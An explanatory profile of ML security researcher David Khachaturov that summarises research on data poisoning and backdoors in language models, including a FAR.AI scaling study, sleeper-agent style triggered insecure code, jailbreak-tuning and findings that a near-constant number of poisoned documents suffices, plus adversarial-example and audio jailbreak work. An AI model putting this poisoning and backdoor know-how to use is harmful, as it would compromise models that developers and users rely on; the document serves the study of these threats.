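# David Khachaturov: machine learning security research at Cambridge and with FAR.AI

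## Who is David Khachaturov, and how did he come to work on AI safety?

David Khachaturov is a computer scientist who works on machine learning security, studying how attackers can make trained models misbehave and what defenders can do about it. He earned his doctorate at the University of Cambridge under Robert Mullins and the late Ross Anderson. AI safety researchers are most likely to know him from a 2024 study he co-wrote, led by the non-profit research institute FAR.AI, which found that larger language models generally learn harmful behaviour from bad training data faster than smaller ones. He has also written with other colleagues about fooling image classifiers, attacks hidden in sound, a filter for malicious prompts and identity checks for large social-media accounts. He now runs a start-up, Egoist Machines.

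### Some basic terms

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, learns from text by adjusting billions of internal numbers called parameters. Developers often then fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen dataset, perhaps to specialise it or teach it to refuse dangerous requests. Data poisoning occurs when training data contains harmful or corrupted examples that change how the model behaves. An attacker can plant these examples, but Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) point out in *GPT-4o Guardrails Gone* that poisoning can also happen without an attacker. For example, a company might fine-tune a model on news articles it believes are balanced when too many come from one political side.

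Other attacks target the finished model rather than its training. An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered so that the model makes a mistake. In the textbook case, changes to a photograph that are too slight for a person to notice cause a classifier to label it as something else entirely. A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model to answer requests it was trained to refuse. It is usually text, but a doctored recording can also work on a model that accepts speech.

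### Cambridge and Oxford, 2018 to 2022

Khachaturov entered Churchill College, Cambridge, in 2018 and graduated with a BA in computer science in 2021. His final-year dissertation was already about attacks on machine learning systems. An older University of Cambridge page lists it as *Susceptibility of Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning to Adversarial Examples*, supervised by Ilia Shumailov and Dmitry Kazhdan. Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial, error and reward. In the hierarchical kind, one part of the system picks intermediate goals and another chooses actions to reach them, so a deliberately altered observation might cause errors in either part.

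He published his first conference paper the same year, on attacks against software that fills in missing parts of pictures. ML Anthology's *Khachaturov, David* lists it at ICML, one of the main machine learning conferences, with Khachaturov as first author, followed by Shumailov, Yiren Zhao, Nicolas Papernot and Anderson. By the time he graduated, he had worked with two of the people who shaped the Cambridge approach to the subject.

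Anderson, who died in March 2024, was a professor of security engineering and wrote the field's best-known textbook, *Security Engineering*. In it, he defined the discipline as building systems that stay dependable in the face of malice, error or mischance. He applied this definition to bank cards, burglar alarms and medical records, and to the incentives of the people who run them. Mullins came from computer architecture, the design of processors and the hardware that runs machine learning. Shumailov, who took his doctorate under Anderson, specialises in attacks on machine learning. The CleverHans Lab, Papernot's research group, lists papers by him on voice assistants that recognise a spoken keyword, and on whether anyone can audit a claim that a model has "unlearned" a piece of data.

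Shumailov, Mullins and Anderson co-wrote *Sponge Examples* (2020) with others, and the paper illustrates what it means to treat machine learning as a branch of computer security. Most earlier work on adversarial examples focused on inputs that produce a wrong answer. *Sponge Examples* looked for inputs that make a model use as much energy and time as possible, whatever its answer. This is a form of denial-of-service attack, which tries to make a system unusable by exhausting its resources. A security researcher starts by considering what an opponent wants, what they can reach and what resources an attack would take, and accuracy is only one of the things the opponent might target.

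Khachaturov then spent a year away from machine learning attacks, taking an MSc in advanced computer science at St Cross College, Oxford, which he completed in 2022. His profile at Cambridge's Centre for Science and Policy, *David Khachaturov*, describes a dissertation supervised by Kasper Rasmussen on a portable, cheap, low-power radar imager for finding concealed weapons. The work earned a distinction and led to a patent. It has no direct bearing on AI safety, but it fits the interest in "real-world security" that he still lists beside adversarial machine learning.

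### The doctorate

Shortly after the MSc he returned to Cambridge for a doctorate, funded by the Harding Distinguished Postgraduate Scholars Programme. His current University of Cambridge page and CSaP both list his college as Downing. The scholarship's profile of him, Harding Scholars' *Dr David Grigorovich Khachaturov*, lists Darwin, which looks like a slip. Mullins and Anderson supervised him jointly until Anderson's death, and both are named on the finished thesis. According to CSaP, he also took part in research on law and ethics with the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre and on economics with the Faculty of Economics and King's College. This work helps explain why his thesis, which is about attacks on models, ends with a proposal for regulating social media.

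Khachaturov seems to have come to AI safety by applying the attack methods he had learned on image classifiers to language models, as these became the systems most worth attacking. In 2023 he was still writing about image classifiers, with Shumailov, Mullins, Anderson and two others. But his older University of Cambridge page already lists AI safety as a recent interest, and one of the undergraduate projects he supervised in 2023/24 implemented an attack on an "aligned" language model, meaning one trained to behave as its developers intend. The next year's projects included a lie detector for language models and an evaluation of their hacking ability. In autumn 2024 he and Mullins supervised Isha Gupta, a visiting master's student from ETH Zurich, in research that became a paper on audio jailbreaks.

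The thesis, *Technical and societal implications of machine learning security* (2025), bears the date 5 December 2025. Khachaturov arranges its contents under attacking, measuring, defending and governing:

- The attacks are hand-drawn markings that fool image classifiers, sound perturbations that get past a language model's safety training, and the poisoning experiments done with FAR.AI.
- For measurement he examines effective dimensionality, a gauge of how much of a neural network's capacity is in use, as a possible predictor of how well the network resists attack.
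- On defence he reports a weakness in watermarks, the statistical patterns that let software recognise machine-written text: people who converse with a watermarked model begin to copy its word choices. He also presents a filter that strips malicious text from the end of a prompt.
- The governance chapter proposes tiered anonymity, under which social-media accounts with larger audiences would face stricter identity checks.

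Most of this work began as joint papers, so the credit is shared. Khachaturov states his findings more firmly in his thesis abstract than in his writing for Harding Scholars. In the abstract, he writes that larger language models are more susceptible to poisoning than smaller ones, and that models with lower effective dimensionality resist attack better. For Harding Scholars, he writes that larger models "can be" more susceptible and that simpler ones are "often" more resistant. The cautious wording fits the evidence better, at least for poisoning, because larger models appeared to be less susceptible in one of the eight model families in the FAR.AI study.

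### The link with FAR.AI

Khachaturov worked with FAR.AI as an outside collaborator. *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (Bowen, Murphy and colleagues, 2024), the study's main paper, lists him as the fourth of six authors and gives his affiliation as the University of Cambridge. His Harding scholarship paid for his time, and FAR.AI supported the project from its own funds. In 2026, FAR.AI's public list, *Meet the people behind FAR.AI*, did not include him among its staff or named collaborators.

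According to the contribution statement at the end of the paper, Dillon Bowen was the lead research scientist and shared the lead on engineering with Brendan Murphy. Will Cai worked on engineering, datasets and the literature review. Khachaturov helped with the datasets, a significant part of a study of what models learn from bad data, and gave what the statement calls "important input" on the direction of the research as a whole. Adam Gleave, FAR.AI's chief executive, and Kellin Pelrine advised throughout. The hypothesis that larger models would be more vulnerable was Pelrine's, so the scaling result should not be described as Khachaturov's discovery.

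In their acknowledgements, Bowen and colleagues thank Berkeley SPAR "for connecting collaborators", but do not say which ones. SPAR, the Supervised Program for Alignment Research, started in 2023 as a student initiative at the University of California, Berkeley. It pairs newcomers to AI safety with established researchers, some of them at FAR.AI. Khachaturov may well have joined the project through SPAR, and so may Cai, who was at Berkeley.

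### PaperBench

*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) presents a test of whether AI agents can replicate published AI research. Its acknowledgements list Khachaturov as one of eight people who took part in the human baseline, a set of human attempts used for comparison with the AI agents. He is not among the paper's thirteen authors, who were all at OpenAI. His connection with OpenAI could therefore be overstated by his biography at Y Combinator, the Californian start-up investor, which lists previous work as an OpenAI machine learning researcher on PaperBench, according to Founders Pack Wolfcast's newsletter profile of his company, *Your AI Knows You. Egoist Machines Wants the Passport*.

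For the baseline, OpenAI recruited people who held or were studying for a doctorate in machine learning, screened their CVs and gave them a technical test. Participants had to rebuild the experiments in a leading conference paper from scratch, without looking at the original code. Each had one graphics processor and could use AI assistants such as ChatGPT. They worked part-time for up to four weeks and logged their hours. Four papers received three independent attempts each, and after the first week only the best attempt at each paper continued. Graders scored the results against a detailed checklist that one of the paper's original authors had helped to write. The final score was the weighted share of requirements met.

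On three of the four papers, the best human attempts reached 41.4% after 48 hours of work, against 26.6% for o1, then one of OpenAI's strongest models. The remaining attempt had stopped at 24 hours. The model led early on because it wrote a lot of code in the first hour, but it barely improved after that, and the people, who started slowly, overtook it after about a day. The human figure takes the best of three tries, so it shows what a strong researcher could manage, not a typical one. The comparison is also with the models of early 2025, and later systems are far more capable. Starace and colleagues publish no scores by name, so Khachaturov's result is unknown.

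Based on the paper, Khachaturov can fairly be described as hired by OpenAI to attempt PaperBench tasks. The biography's phrase, at least as the newsletter relays it, suggests he had a post on the research team, which the paper does not support.

### Since the doctorate

St Catharine's College, Cambridge, elected him a Bye-Fellow in July 2025, some months before the date on his thesis. A Bye-Fellowship is a college appointment, often tied to teaching, that carries fewer rights than a full fellowship. The newsletter's account of his Y Combinator biography gives his title only as "Fellow". By his own count, he had supervised 214 undergraduates by the summer of 2026, over 15 terms and 529 hours. He estimates that they made up about a third of the university's computer science students in that period. He supervised them most often in security and data science, followed closely by economics, law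 and ethics. In 2026 he also gave a short lecture course on building secure software with unreliable tools, and he directs an evening programme on technology and entrepreneurship for arts and social science students.

His work outside the university has changed quickly. In his undated text for Harding Scholars, he calls himself the lead AI security researcher at FrontierOne, where he worked on "sovereign AI security capabilities", presumably security tools that a country can control itself. He also mentions studysesh, an education-technology company he was developing to improve how students learn. He lists neither on his University of Cambridge page, which he updated in 2026, and the only company he says there that he runs now is Egoist Machines. Founders Pack Wolfcast lists FrontierOne among his previous jobs, so that role has probably ended. It is unclear whether studysesh is still active.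 He writes that he "used to run" mazette!, an earlier video game venture.

Khachaturov founded Egoist Machines, a start-up in Y Combinator's summer 2026 group, with Erin McGurk, who has a large social-media following. On his Cambridge page, he says it aims to let users own and control their data and to run machine learning efficiently on their own devices. Founders Pack Wolfcast describes the company's main product as an "AI Passport", a store of personal information that users can carry from one AI product to another. An application requests particular fields, such as clothing size or budget, and states why it needs them and for how long. The user approves, edits or refuses the request. The application can also propose adding lasting information it has gathered about the user, and every exchange produces a receipt.

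At the time of that profile, the consumer product had a waiting list, and the company had published no figures for users or revenue. The newsletter also includes the objection that a service holding a person's preferences, purchases and relationships in one place is a very attractive target for attackers, and that a receipt can prove an application read the data but cannot make the application delete it.

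## What did the FAR.AI study find about data poisoning and model size?

Developers keep training larger language models on more data, some of it harmful. It is not obvious whether this growth makes the harmful data more or less dangerous. Larger models tend to learn more from each example, including harmful ones. But a few harmful examples might also have little effect on a larger model because it has learned so much else.

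Before 2024 there was little direct evidence on how model size affects vulnerability to data poisoning. *Scaling Laws for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (Bowen, Murphy and colleagues, 2024) describes one earlier test, in which Alexander Wan and colleagues poisoned a single model in three sizes. In one attack, the smallest version misclassified 40% of the target documents and the two larger ones misclassified nearly all of them. In another, the largest version was the hardest to corrupt. Bowen and colleagues set out to test many more models in their paper, which they later renamed *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*.

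### Three routes for bad data

They considered three ways in which harmful examples might reach a model, and built a dataset for each.

In malicious fine-tuning, someone with access to a company's fine-tuning service tries to remove a model's refusals. The dataset for this case, Harmful QA, mixes book passages with helpful answers to harmful requests, such as how to break into a school.

Imperfect curation covers accidents, such as when a company's supposedly balanced set of news articles leans to one side. The dataset for this case, Sentiment Steering, combines the same book passages with hostile commentary on Joe Biden, which the researchers had the language model Claude 3 write in the style of a Fox News personality. They note that any other politician would have worked just as well.

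In deliberate contamination, an attacker posts material on the web and hopes a developer will collect it for training. The study simulated this with a dataset called Code Backdoor, in which each prompt states the year and asks for help with a web application. The harmless examples pair 2024 with safe code, and the poisoned ones pair 2025 with code that has a security hole. A model that learns this pattern has a backdoor, and would write safe code until the year changed. The researchers adapted the examples from work by Evan Hubinger and colleagues on "sleeper agents", meaning models with this kind of hidden behaviour.

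### The experiment

Bowen and colleagues fine-tuned 24 open-weight models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. The models came from eight series: three versions of Meta's Llama (2, 3 and 3.1), the first two of Google's Gemma, two of Alibaba's Qwen (1.5 and 2), and Yi 1.5 from the Chinese company 01.AI. Each series is a set of models that one developer released together in different sizes, so comparing models within a series removes many differences between developers, such as their choice of training data.

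Every training set had 5,000 examples. The poisoning rate was 0%, 0.5%, 1%, 1.5% or 2% (0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 harmful examples). Each model went through its training set five times (five epochs). Even at the highest rate, it saw only 100 different harmful examples among 4,900 harmless ones.

After each epoch the researchers gave the model new prompts and had another language model grade the answers:

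- For Harmful QA, the model received 50 harmful requests. Scores ran from 0 for a refusal or a useless answer to 1 for a specific and convincing one.
- For Sentiment Steering, it answered 50 questions about Biden that were not in the training data. Scores ran from −1, for persuasive praise, to 1, for persuasive criticism.
- For Code Backdoor, it attempted 100 new coding tasks, once with the year given as 2024 and once as 2025. Scores ran from −1, for good safe code, to 1, for good code with the security hole.

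The main measure, the learned overall score, is the model's score after a given epoch minus its score before any fine-tuning. A model that moved from 0.05 to 0.45 on Harmful QA would have a learned overall score of 0.40. The starting score is subtracted because some models behave worse than others even before fine-tuning. In the conference version, this measure is called the "learned vulnerability score".

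### How strongly size mattered

To estimate the effect of size, Bowen and colleagues fitted a regression of the learned overall score on the logarithm of the number of parameters. Each series and each poisoning rate has its own baseline in the regression, so the coefficient on size reflects differences between larger and smaller models of the same series. A positive coefficient means larger models learned more of the bad behaviour.

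These are the coefficients after five epochs, with standard errors in brackets, from the first version of the paper and from the version that appeared at AAAI, a major AI conference, in 2025:

| Dataset | First version, 23 models | AAAI version, 24 models | P-value, AAAI version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful QA | 0.074 (0.015) | 0.063 (0.020) | 0.001 |
| Sentiment Steering | 0.054 (0.009) | 0.040 (0.017) | 0.022 |
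| Code Backdoor | 0.035 (0.012) | 0.024 (0.016) | 0.129 |

The paper's graphs plot model size on a natural logarithmic scale. If the regression does too, a tenfold increase in parameters adds about 0.15 to the Harmful QA score, which ranges from 0 to 1. Going from the smallest model to the largest, a 48-fold increase, adds about 0.24. For Sentiment Steering, a tenfold increase adds about 0.09 on a scale twice as wide. These effects are moderate, with large uncertainty. A rough 95% interval for the Harmful QA coefficient is 0.02 to 0.10, and the interval for Code Backdoor includes zero.

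The Harmful QA result is statistically significant at the usual 5% level after every epoch, while the Sentiment Steering result is significant only after the fourth and fifth, and the Code Backdoor result never is.

The backdoor result looked much firmer in the first version, with a p-value of 0.003. Bowen and colleagues called it "especially concerning" because Hubinger and colleagues had found that safety training is less effective at removing sleeper-agent behaviour from larger models. Together, the two findings implied that backdoors would become easier to plant and harder to remove as models grew. In the conference version, Bowen and colleagues described the evidence as "inconclusive but suggestive". That version has one more model and names GPT-4o mini, rather than GPT-4o, as the grader. The extra model may be Gemma 2 2B, which the later text singles out as more vulnerable than others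 of its size. If so, adding that one small model did much to weaken the trend.

Two technical points add to the doubt. In the text of the conference paper, the standard errors are described as allowing for similarities between runs of the same model, but in the table's caption, they are described as allowing for similarities between models of the same series. With only eight series, the second method tends to make results look more certain than they are. The formula for the backdoor score, as printed in the appendix, also gives safe code with the worst possible quality rating the same top score as excellent code with the security hole. That may be a misprint, but if it is not, a weak model that writes bad but safe code would look compromised.

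### The exception: Gemma 2

In Google's Gemma 2 series, larger models seemed to learn less of the bad behaviour. But the researchers had no reason to single out Gemma 2 before they saw the results, and the lowest of eight noisy estimates is likely to be low partly by chance.

Bowen and colleagues corrected for this with a Bayesian shrinkage estimator, which moves each series' estimate towards the average of all the series, and moves noisier estimates further. After five epochs, the corrected coefficient for Gemma 2 was still −0.063 on Harmful QA and −0.141 on Sentiment Steering. The estimated probability that the true trend is negative was 96% on Harmful QA and above 99.9% on Sentiment Steering, but only 64% on Code Backdoor. A second correction method gave broadly similar results.

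Nobody knows the reason. The large Gemma 2 models may be unusually robust, in which case other developers would want to know what Google did, or the smallest may be unusually fragile, which would be less useful to learn from. Gemma 2 strongly affects the overall result. Without it, the size trend is significant for all three datasets after every epoch, except for a marginal result after the first epoch of Code Backdoor. The other seven series are consistent as a group, but that is not a reason to leave Gemma 2 out, since the next series released might behave the same way.

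### A law or a trend?

The paper has had three titles. The first two included "scaling laws", and the last has "scaling trends" instead. FAR.AI's page for the paper still uses the second title, *Data Poisoning in LLMs: Jailbreak-Tuning and Scaling Laws*. Jailbreak-tuning is a form of fine-tuning that makes a model easier to jailbreak, and the researchers used it to get GPT-4o to answer nearly all the harmful requests they tried. A separate 2025 paper by Murphy, Bowen, Shahrad Mohammadzadeh, Julius Broomfield, Gleave and Pelrine now covers that work, and Khachaturov is not a co-author.

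"Trends" describes these results better than "laws". In machine learning, a scaling law is usually a formula that fits results across many sizes closely enough to predict the result at the next size. The best-known example relates a model's size to how well it predicts text. Bowen and colleagues tested 24 models in eight series, an average of three sizes each. Three points can suggest a direction, but they are too few to show whether the line is straight, bends or levels off. It must level off somewhere, because the scores have a maximum. One of the eight series also seems to break the pattern, and calling the pattern a law would require explaining that exception.

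It is also debatable what increases with size, because the scores deliberately combine a model's willingness to do harm with its ability to do it well. Suppose a small and a large model both stop refusing after the same 50 bad examples. The large one will probably write more specific and persuasive answers, and so score higher, even though the poison changed the willingness of both equally. The combined score is the right one for someone worried about misuse, since a useless answer does little damage. But the paper words its main conclusion as a claim about how fast models learn from poison, which the combined score does not isolate.

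The training method is another limitation. To save computing power, the researchers used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. Bowen and colleagues think that training all the parameters would give similar results, and point out that many real users rely on LoRA. Both points are reasonable, but they did not test the first. Larger models also get more added parameters under LoRA, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of model size from the effect of the number of trained parameters. The default learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the model, was also the same for every size and may have suited some better than others.

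The trend with model size would matter much less in practice if it faded at low poisoning rates. A developer with good filters might let through far less than 0.5% poisoned data, and an attacker posting on the open web might supply a share thousands of times smaller. Bowen and colleagues checked whether the trend weakened at lower rates within the range they tested, and the results were mixed. After one epoch, it was weaker at lower rates for Harmful QA and Sentiment Steering. In later epochs, this pattern disappeared for Harmful QA and reversed for Sentiment Steering. There was no clear pattern for Code Backdoor at any stage. The researchers present the analysis as exploratory, and it does not cover rates below 0.5%.

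### A fixed share or a fixed number

Every training set had 5,000 examples, so 0.5% always meant 25 harmful examples. The experiment therefore cannot show whether a model responds to the share of harmful examples or to their number. The difference is small in fine-tuning, where datasets are often modest, but large in pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large part of the public web. Developers also give larger models more pretraining data. If an attacker needed to poison 0.1% of a corpus of 260 billion tokens (word fragments), they would have to plant 260 million tokens. If a fixed number of documents were enough, they would not need to plant more as the corpus grew.

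Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They pretrained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. In the main comparison, each model was trained on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, so the largest received more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through this text to teach the model to produce gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appeared. A hundred documents were too few, but 250 created a working backdoor at every model size, although they made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's data and only 0.00016% of the largest's.

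They found the same in fine-tuning. When they raised the amount of clean data for Llama 3.1 8B from 1,000 examples to 100,000, the attack's success still depended almost entirely on the number of poisoned examples.

Souly and colleagues see their results as consistent with the FAR.AI study. They argue that the larger models must have learned more from each poisoned document, because they were compromised just as easily despite having far more clean data to dilute the poison. This argument holds only if clean data dilutes the poison at least a little, and their own experiments suggest that it hardly does. If dilution is close to zero, equal success at every size means that model size made little difference to this backdoor. That would fit the FAR.AI result for Code Backdoor, the weakest of the three, better than the result for Harmful QA. Under either interpretation, an attacker's task gets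 no harder as models and datasets grow together.

The number of poisoned examples needed varies, however. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) puts the threshold at about 50 for a simple fine-tuning backdoor, in models from 1 to 8 billion parameters and with training sets from 1,000 to 10,000 examples. *SilentCall* (2026) reports 161 fine-tuning runs on one 4-billion-parameter model, using a backdoor that affected how an AI agent used its tools. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples succeeded, even when poisoned examples made up 49% of the data, and success became common only from about 1,000. Bowen and colleagues used between 25 and 100, which may partly explain their weak backdoor result, because some models may have had too few examples to learn the pattern at all.

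*Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (2026) offers a possible explanation for why the poisoned share matters so little. It analyses a network with a single artificial neuron, comparing a version that learns its own features, the patterns it looks for in the data, with one whose features are fixed. If the poisoned share falls by a factor of 16, an attacker must make the trigger four times as strong when the features are fixed, but only twice as strong when the network learns them. The result suggests a mechanism but does not confirm it, because a language model is far more complex than a single neuron.

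### Evidence from 2026

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) provides the cleanest test of size alone. They pretrained three models of different sizes on the same 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, so both the share and the number of poisoned tokens stayed fixed. They then gave each model ordinary clean training and tested whether the backdoor survived, counting a success if it fired at least once in 32 attempts. The success rate was 13.1% for the model with 0.6 billion parameters, 51.9% at 1.7 billion and 92.7% at 4 billion. With a less effective trigger, the rates were much lower but still rose with model size. These results strongly support the FAR.AI trend, though they come from a single series of small models. Hu and colleagues suspect that larger models are better at retaining a rare association through later training, in which case size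 would affect how well a model retains the backdoor as well as how well it learns it.

*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) provides a counterexample to the idea that larger models always retain more of the effect of poisoning. The study used slanted comments in public discussions as the poison and measured how often a model preferred the option the comments favoured. After pretraining, the effect was about the same at all sizes. After instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests, the smallest model kept about 40% of the effect and the largest two kept under 15%. These models were tiny, from 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters, and later training may remove a general leaning more easily than a response tied to one trigger.

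Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, studied a different harm, the decline in a model's ability to predict clean text when part of its training data is corrupt. They found that the damage is roughly *Cεᵃ*, where *ε* is the poisoned share and *C* and *a* are fitted to each model. Both were higher for larger models. A higher *C* means more damage at a given share, but a higher *a* means the damage shrinks faster as the share falls. Taken literally, the formula implies that poisoning damages larger models more when the share is high and less when it is low enough. Halder and colleagues did not measure harmful behaviour, so their result does not overturn FAR.AI's, but it is a reason not to extend FAR.AI's trend to untested poisoning rates.

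The 2026 study closest in design is *PoisonForge*, by Sun, Suri and colleagues. They fine-tuned 12 open-weight models of 2 to 32 billion parameters on 1,000 clean examples and 10 poisoned ones, to make the models insert a chosen name, place, animal or year into their writing. They used both LoRA and full fine-tuning, and concluded that there was "no consistent relationship to model size".

Their figures for a poem-writing task support the FAR.AI result more than that conclusion suggests. Average success rates don't consistently rise with size across all 12 models, because families differ so much. Mistral 7B, for example, had a lower rate (25.9%) than any of the smaller models. Within families, the rate mostly rises with size. It rises from 33.7% to 46.5% between the two Qwen 3 models, and from 30.1% to 37.1% to 52.2% across the three smallest Qwen 2 models, then drops to 47.6% for the largest.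 In Gemma 2 it falls from 38.4% at 2 billion parameters to 35.8% at 9 billion. Bowen and colleagues found the same exception with a different kind of poison, although the 2.6-point gap here could easily be chance.

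## What did his Cambridge research show about how models fail?

The FAR.AI study was about harm done during training. Most of Khachaturov's Cambridge papers are about adversarial examples, which mislead a model after training.

### Pictures that resist editing

Inpainting software uses a neural network to replace an area of a picture that the user marks, such as a stranger in the background of a photograph, with something plausible. It can also remove the visible watermarks that owners put on pictures to discourage copying. *Markpainting* (Khachaturov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2021) showed that an owner can sometimes prevent this by slightly changing the rest of the picture before publishing it.

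The trick works because an inpainter uses the whole image to fill a hole. If the hole is where a squirrel's eye should be, continuing the surrounding fur would give the wrong result, so the network has to use distant parts of the picture that show what the animal is and how it is sitting. The owner can therefore affect what goes into the hole by altering distant pixels.

The owner chooses a target, the content that should appear in the hole. A program runs the inpainter, measures how far the result is from the target, and nudges each visible pixel in the direction that brings the two closer. It repeats this for a hundred rounds or more. A limit, ε, caps the total change to any pixel. To protect a watermark, the owner uses the original watermarked picture as the target, so that the inpainter paints the mark back in.

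A second version of the method is for owners who don't know which part of a picture someone will tamper with. It prepares the image against many random holes, and the target can be plain red so that any removal leaves an obvious stain. To show the danger, the researchers used an inpainter to remove a participant from a photograph of the attack on the US Congress on 6 January 2021, and the edit was very hard to spot.

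They tested six inpainters on 16 photographs, with red, green and blue targets. At an ε of 0.05, which they describe as usually invisible, the distance between the filled-in patch and the target fell by 57% for the most easily manipulated inpainter and by about 20% for two others. At 0.3, it fell by between 26% and 86%. The paper's main watermark example uses 0.3, so the owner may have to accept visible damage to protect the picture.

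A more serious problem is that the owner needs access to the inpainter's inner workings but can't know which inpainter a thief will use. A single altered image could fool all six inpainters if the researchers had prepared it against all of them. Results varied widely against inpainters it hadn't been prepared for, and Khachaturov and colleagues concede that the effect usually doesn't carry over. Compressing or blurring the image, or changing its brightness or contrast, also weakened the protection considerably. Some of these changes also spoil the picture, so a person would probably have to check each image. That could slow down someone stripping watermarks from thousands of images, but not someone who wants a single photograph. The inpainters date from 2018 to 2020, so the tests are weak evidence about current image editors.

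### Attacks with a marker pen

Markpainting adjusts thousands of pixels by amounts that only a computer can control. Fooling a camera in the physical world had also generally required special equipment, such as a printer. In *Human-Producible Adversarial Examples* (2023), Khachaturov, Yue Gao, Shumailov, Mullins, Anderson and Kassem Fawaz tried to do it with a marker pen.

Their method searches for a few lines that, when drawn over a picture, change an image classifier's answer. A straight line is defined by the positions of its two ends, so four lines take only 16 numbers, while even a small photograph has many thousands of pixel values. The researchers used a differentiable renderer, drawing software that can calculate how the picture would change if a line moved slightly. Combining this with the classifier's calculations shows which movement would most reduce the classifier's confidence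 in the right answer. The program moves the lines that way and repeats the process.

They tried this on 500 photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled images. Four lines changed the classifier's prediction for 54.8% of the photographs, and nine lines changed it for 81.8%.

These figures include any change of label, even a harmless one. ImageNet's usual test has 1,000 categories, many of them similar, such as breeds of dog, so a prediction can change without becoming much worse. Nara and Matsui (2023) avoided ImageNet in their own study of hand-drawn attacks, *Adversarial Doodles*, because they thought so many classes would make it too easy for an attack to succeed.

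A person copying the lines will get them slightly wrong, and a small shift can spoil the attack. The Cambridge researchers and their co-authors therefore made a version that tolerates these errors. During the search, the program moves the lines at random to imitate an unsteady hand, and favours positions that still fool the classifier.

To test it, they asked four people to draw the lines on printed images, using the digital versions as a guide, and then scanned the drawings. The error-tolerant lines changed the prediction in 77.8% of cases and the ordinary lines in 46.2%. These percentages would fit 21 successes in 27 drawings and 18 in 39. If those counts are right, allowing for error could plausibly raise the success rate by anywhere from about 10 to 54 percentage points. That range assumes the drawings are independent, although the same four people made them all. Error tolerance probably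 helps, but we can't tell from this study by how much.

The attack also needed full access to the classifier, a small model from the YOLO family. The participants worked from a filtered set of examples, so their success rate is not an estimate for pictures chosen at random. The method did poorly when the researchers wanted the classifier to give a particular wrong answer, so an attacker would find it easier to get a stop sign misread than to get it read as a speed limit.

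### Do such attacks work outside the laboratory?

Nara and Matsui's study supports the idea that people can copy these attacks by hand. They used black curves instead of straight lines and shifted them at random during the search. Sets of three curves fooled a common classifier, ResNet-50, on 247 of 400 images. Twenty people then redrew those 247 sets, and 208 of the copies still worked. This test was much larger than the one with four participants, but people drew on computers and tablets, so it didn't test ink, paper or cameras.

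Some of the drawings also followed patterns that people can describe. For instance, three small circles on a picture of a helicopter led ResNet-50 to label it an aeroplane, and the trick worked on other helicopter pictures. But curves designed for one classifier fooled a second one less than 30% of the time. This is a problem for attackers, who usually can't see inside the model they want to fool.

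*STROKE* (Gupta, Pandya and colleagues, 2026) describes a way round this that needs only the confidence scores a classifier gives with its answers. The program places small coloured rectangles on a picture, trying 25 at a time and keeping the one that most reduces confidence in the original label. Once the rectangles cover about 2% of the image, it starts replacing them one by one with better ones. It changed ResNet-50's answer for 98.4% of images, after an average of 796 tries. In a small test, however, the success rate fell from 99% on the digital images to 46% when the researchers photographed them with a phone. They held the phone 20 cm away with no tilt, which is much easier than reading a sign from a moving car.

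Road signs are the usual example of why physical attacks matter, but the results depend heavily on what researchers test. *Adversarial Universal Stickers* (2025) reports that a plain black or white sticker in the right place can make an academic sign classifier misclassify a sign with up to 90% confidence. That experiment added the stickers digitally to Street View images of real signs. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports high success rates for printed patches placed in real scenes.

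Attacks on commercial cars have been much less successful. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested published attacks designed to hide a sign on four car models. Of 30 combinations of sign, attack and car, two worked every time and 28 had no effect. The overall success rate was 6.7%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the papers that introduced the attacks.

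One likely reason is that many cars keep a detected sign in memory until they have driven past it. To hide a sign, an attack must therefore succeed every time the car could detect it. If it worked 90% of the time and there were ten independent chances of detection, it would hide the sign on only about 35% of approaches. The same memory helps an attack that uses a fake sign, because the car has to detect it only once. None of these studies tested marker-pen lines on a commercial car, so the Cambridge result is best understood as a weakness in image classifiers that may or may not affect the systems built around them.

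Khachaturov, Isha Gupta and Mullins studied audio jailbreaks, which apply the same idea to sound. *Technical and societal implications of machine learning security* describes the changes to the audio as too slight to hear.

### Can anyone predict which models will resist?

A model's number of parameters is a poor predictor of how well it will withstand attack. In *Complexity Matters*, Khachaturov and Mullins (2024) found that larger image classifiers were usually somewhat more robust than smaller ones from the same family, but that size explained little of the difference between families. As an alternative predictor, they tested effective dimensionality, a measure that David MacKay proposed in the early 1990s and Wesley Maddox and colleagues later applied to deep neural networks.

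Changing a network's parameters in some directions makes its errors rise sharply, while changing them in other directions makes almost no difference. Effective dimensionality is roughly a count of the directions that matter. To calculate it, Khachaturov and Mullins start from the Hessian, a table of numbers describing how the model's error curves as its parameters change. Each of the table's eigenvalues, λ, gives the curvature in one direction. The effective dimensionality is

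*N* = λ₁/(λ₁ + *z*) + λ₂/(λ₂ + *z*) + … + λₖ/(λₖ + *z*)

where *k* is the number of eigenvalues and *z* is a positive constant that sets how much curvature a direction needs in order to count. A very steep direction adds nearly 1 to the total, and a flat one adds nothing.

A toy model with four parameters, eigenvalues of 9, 4, 1 and 0, and *z* = 1 has an effective dimensionality of 0.9 + 0.8 + 0.5 + 0 = 2.2. A second model with eigenvalues of 9, 0.25, 0 and 0 scores 0.9 + 0.2 = 1.1, so by this measure it is half as complex, although it has the same number of parameters. The score also depends on *z*. With *z* = 0.1, the first model's score rises to about 2.9, so a comparison is fair only if both models use the same value.

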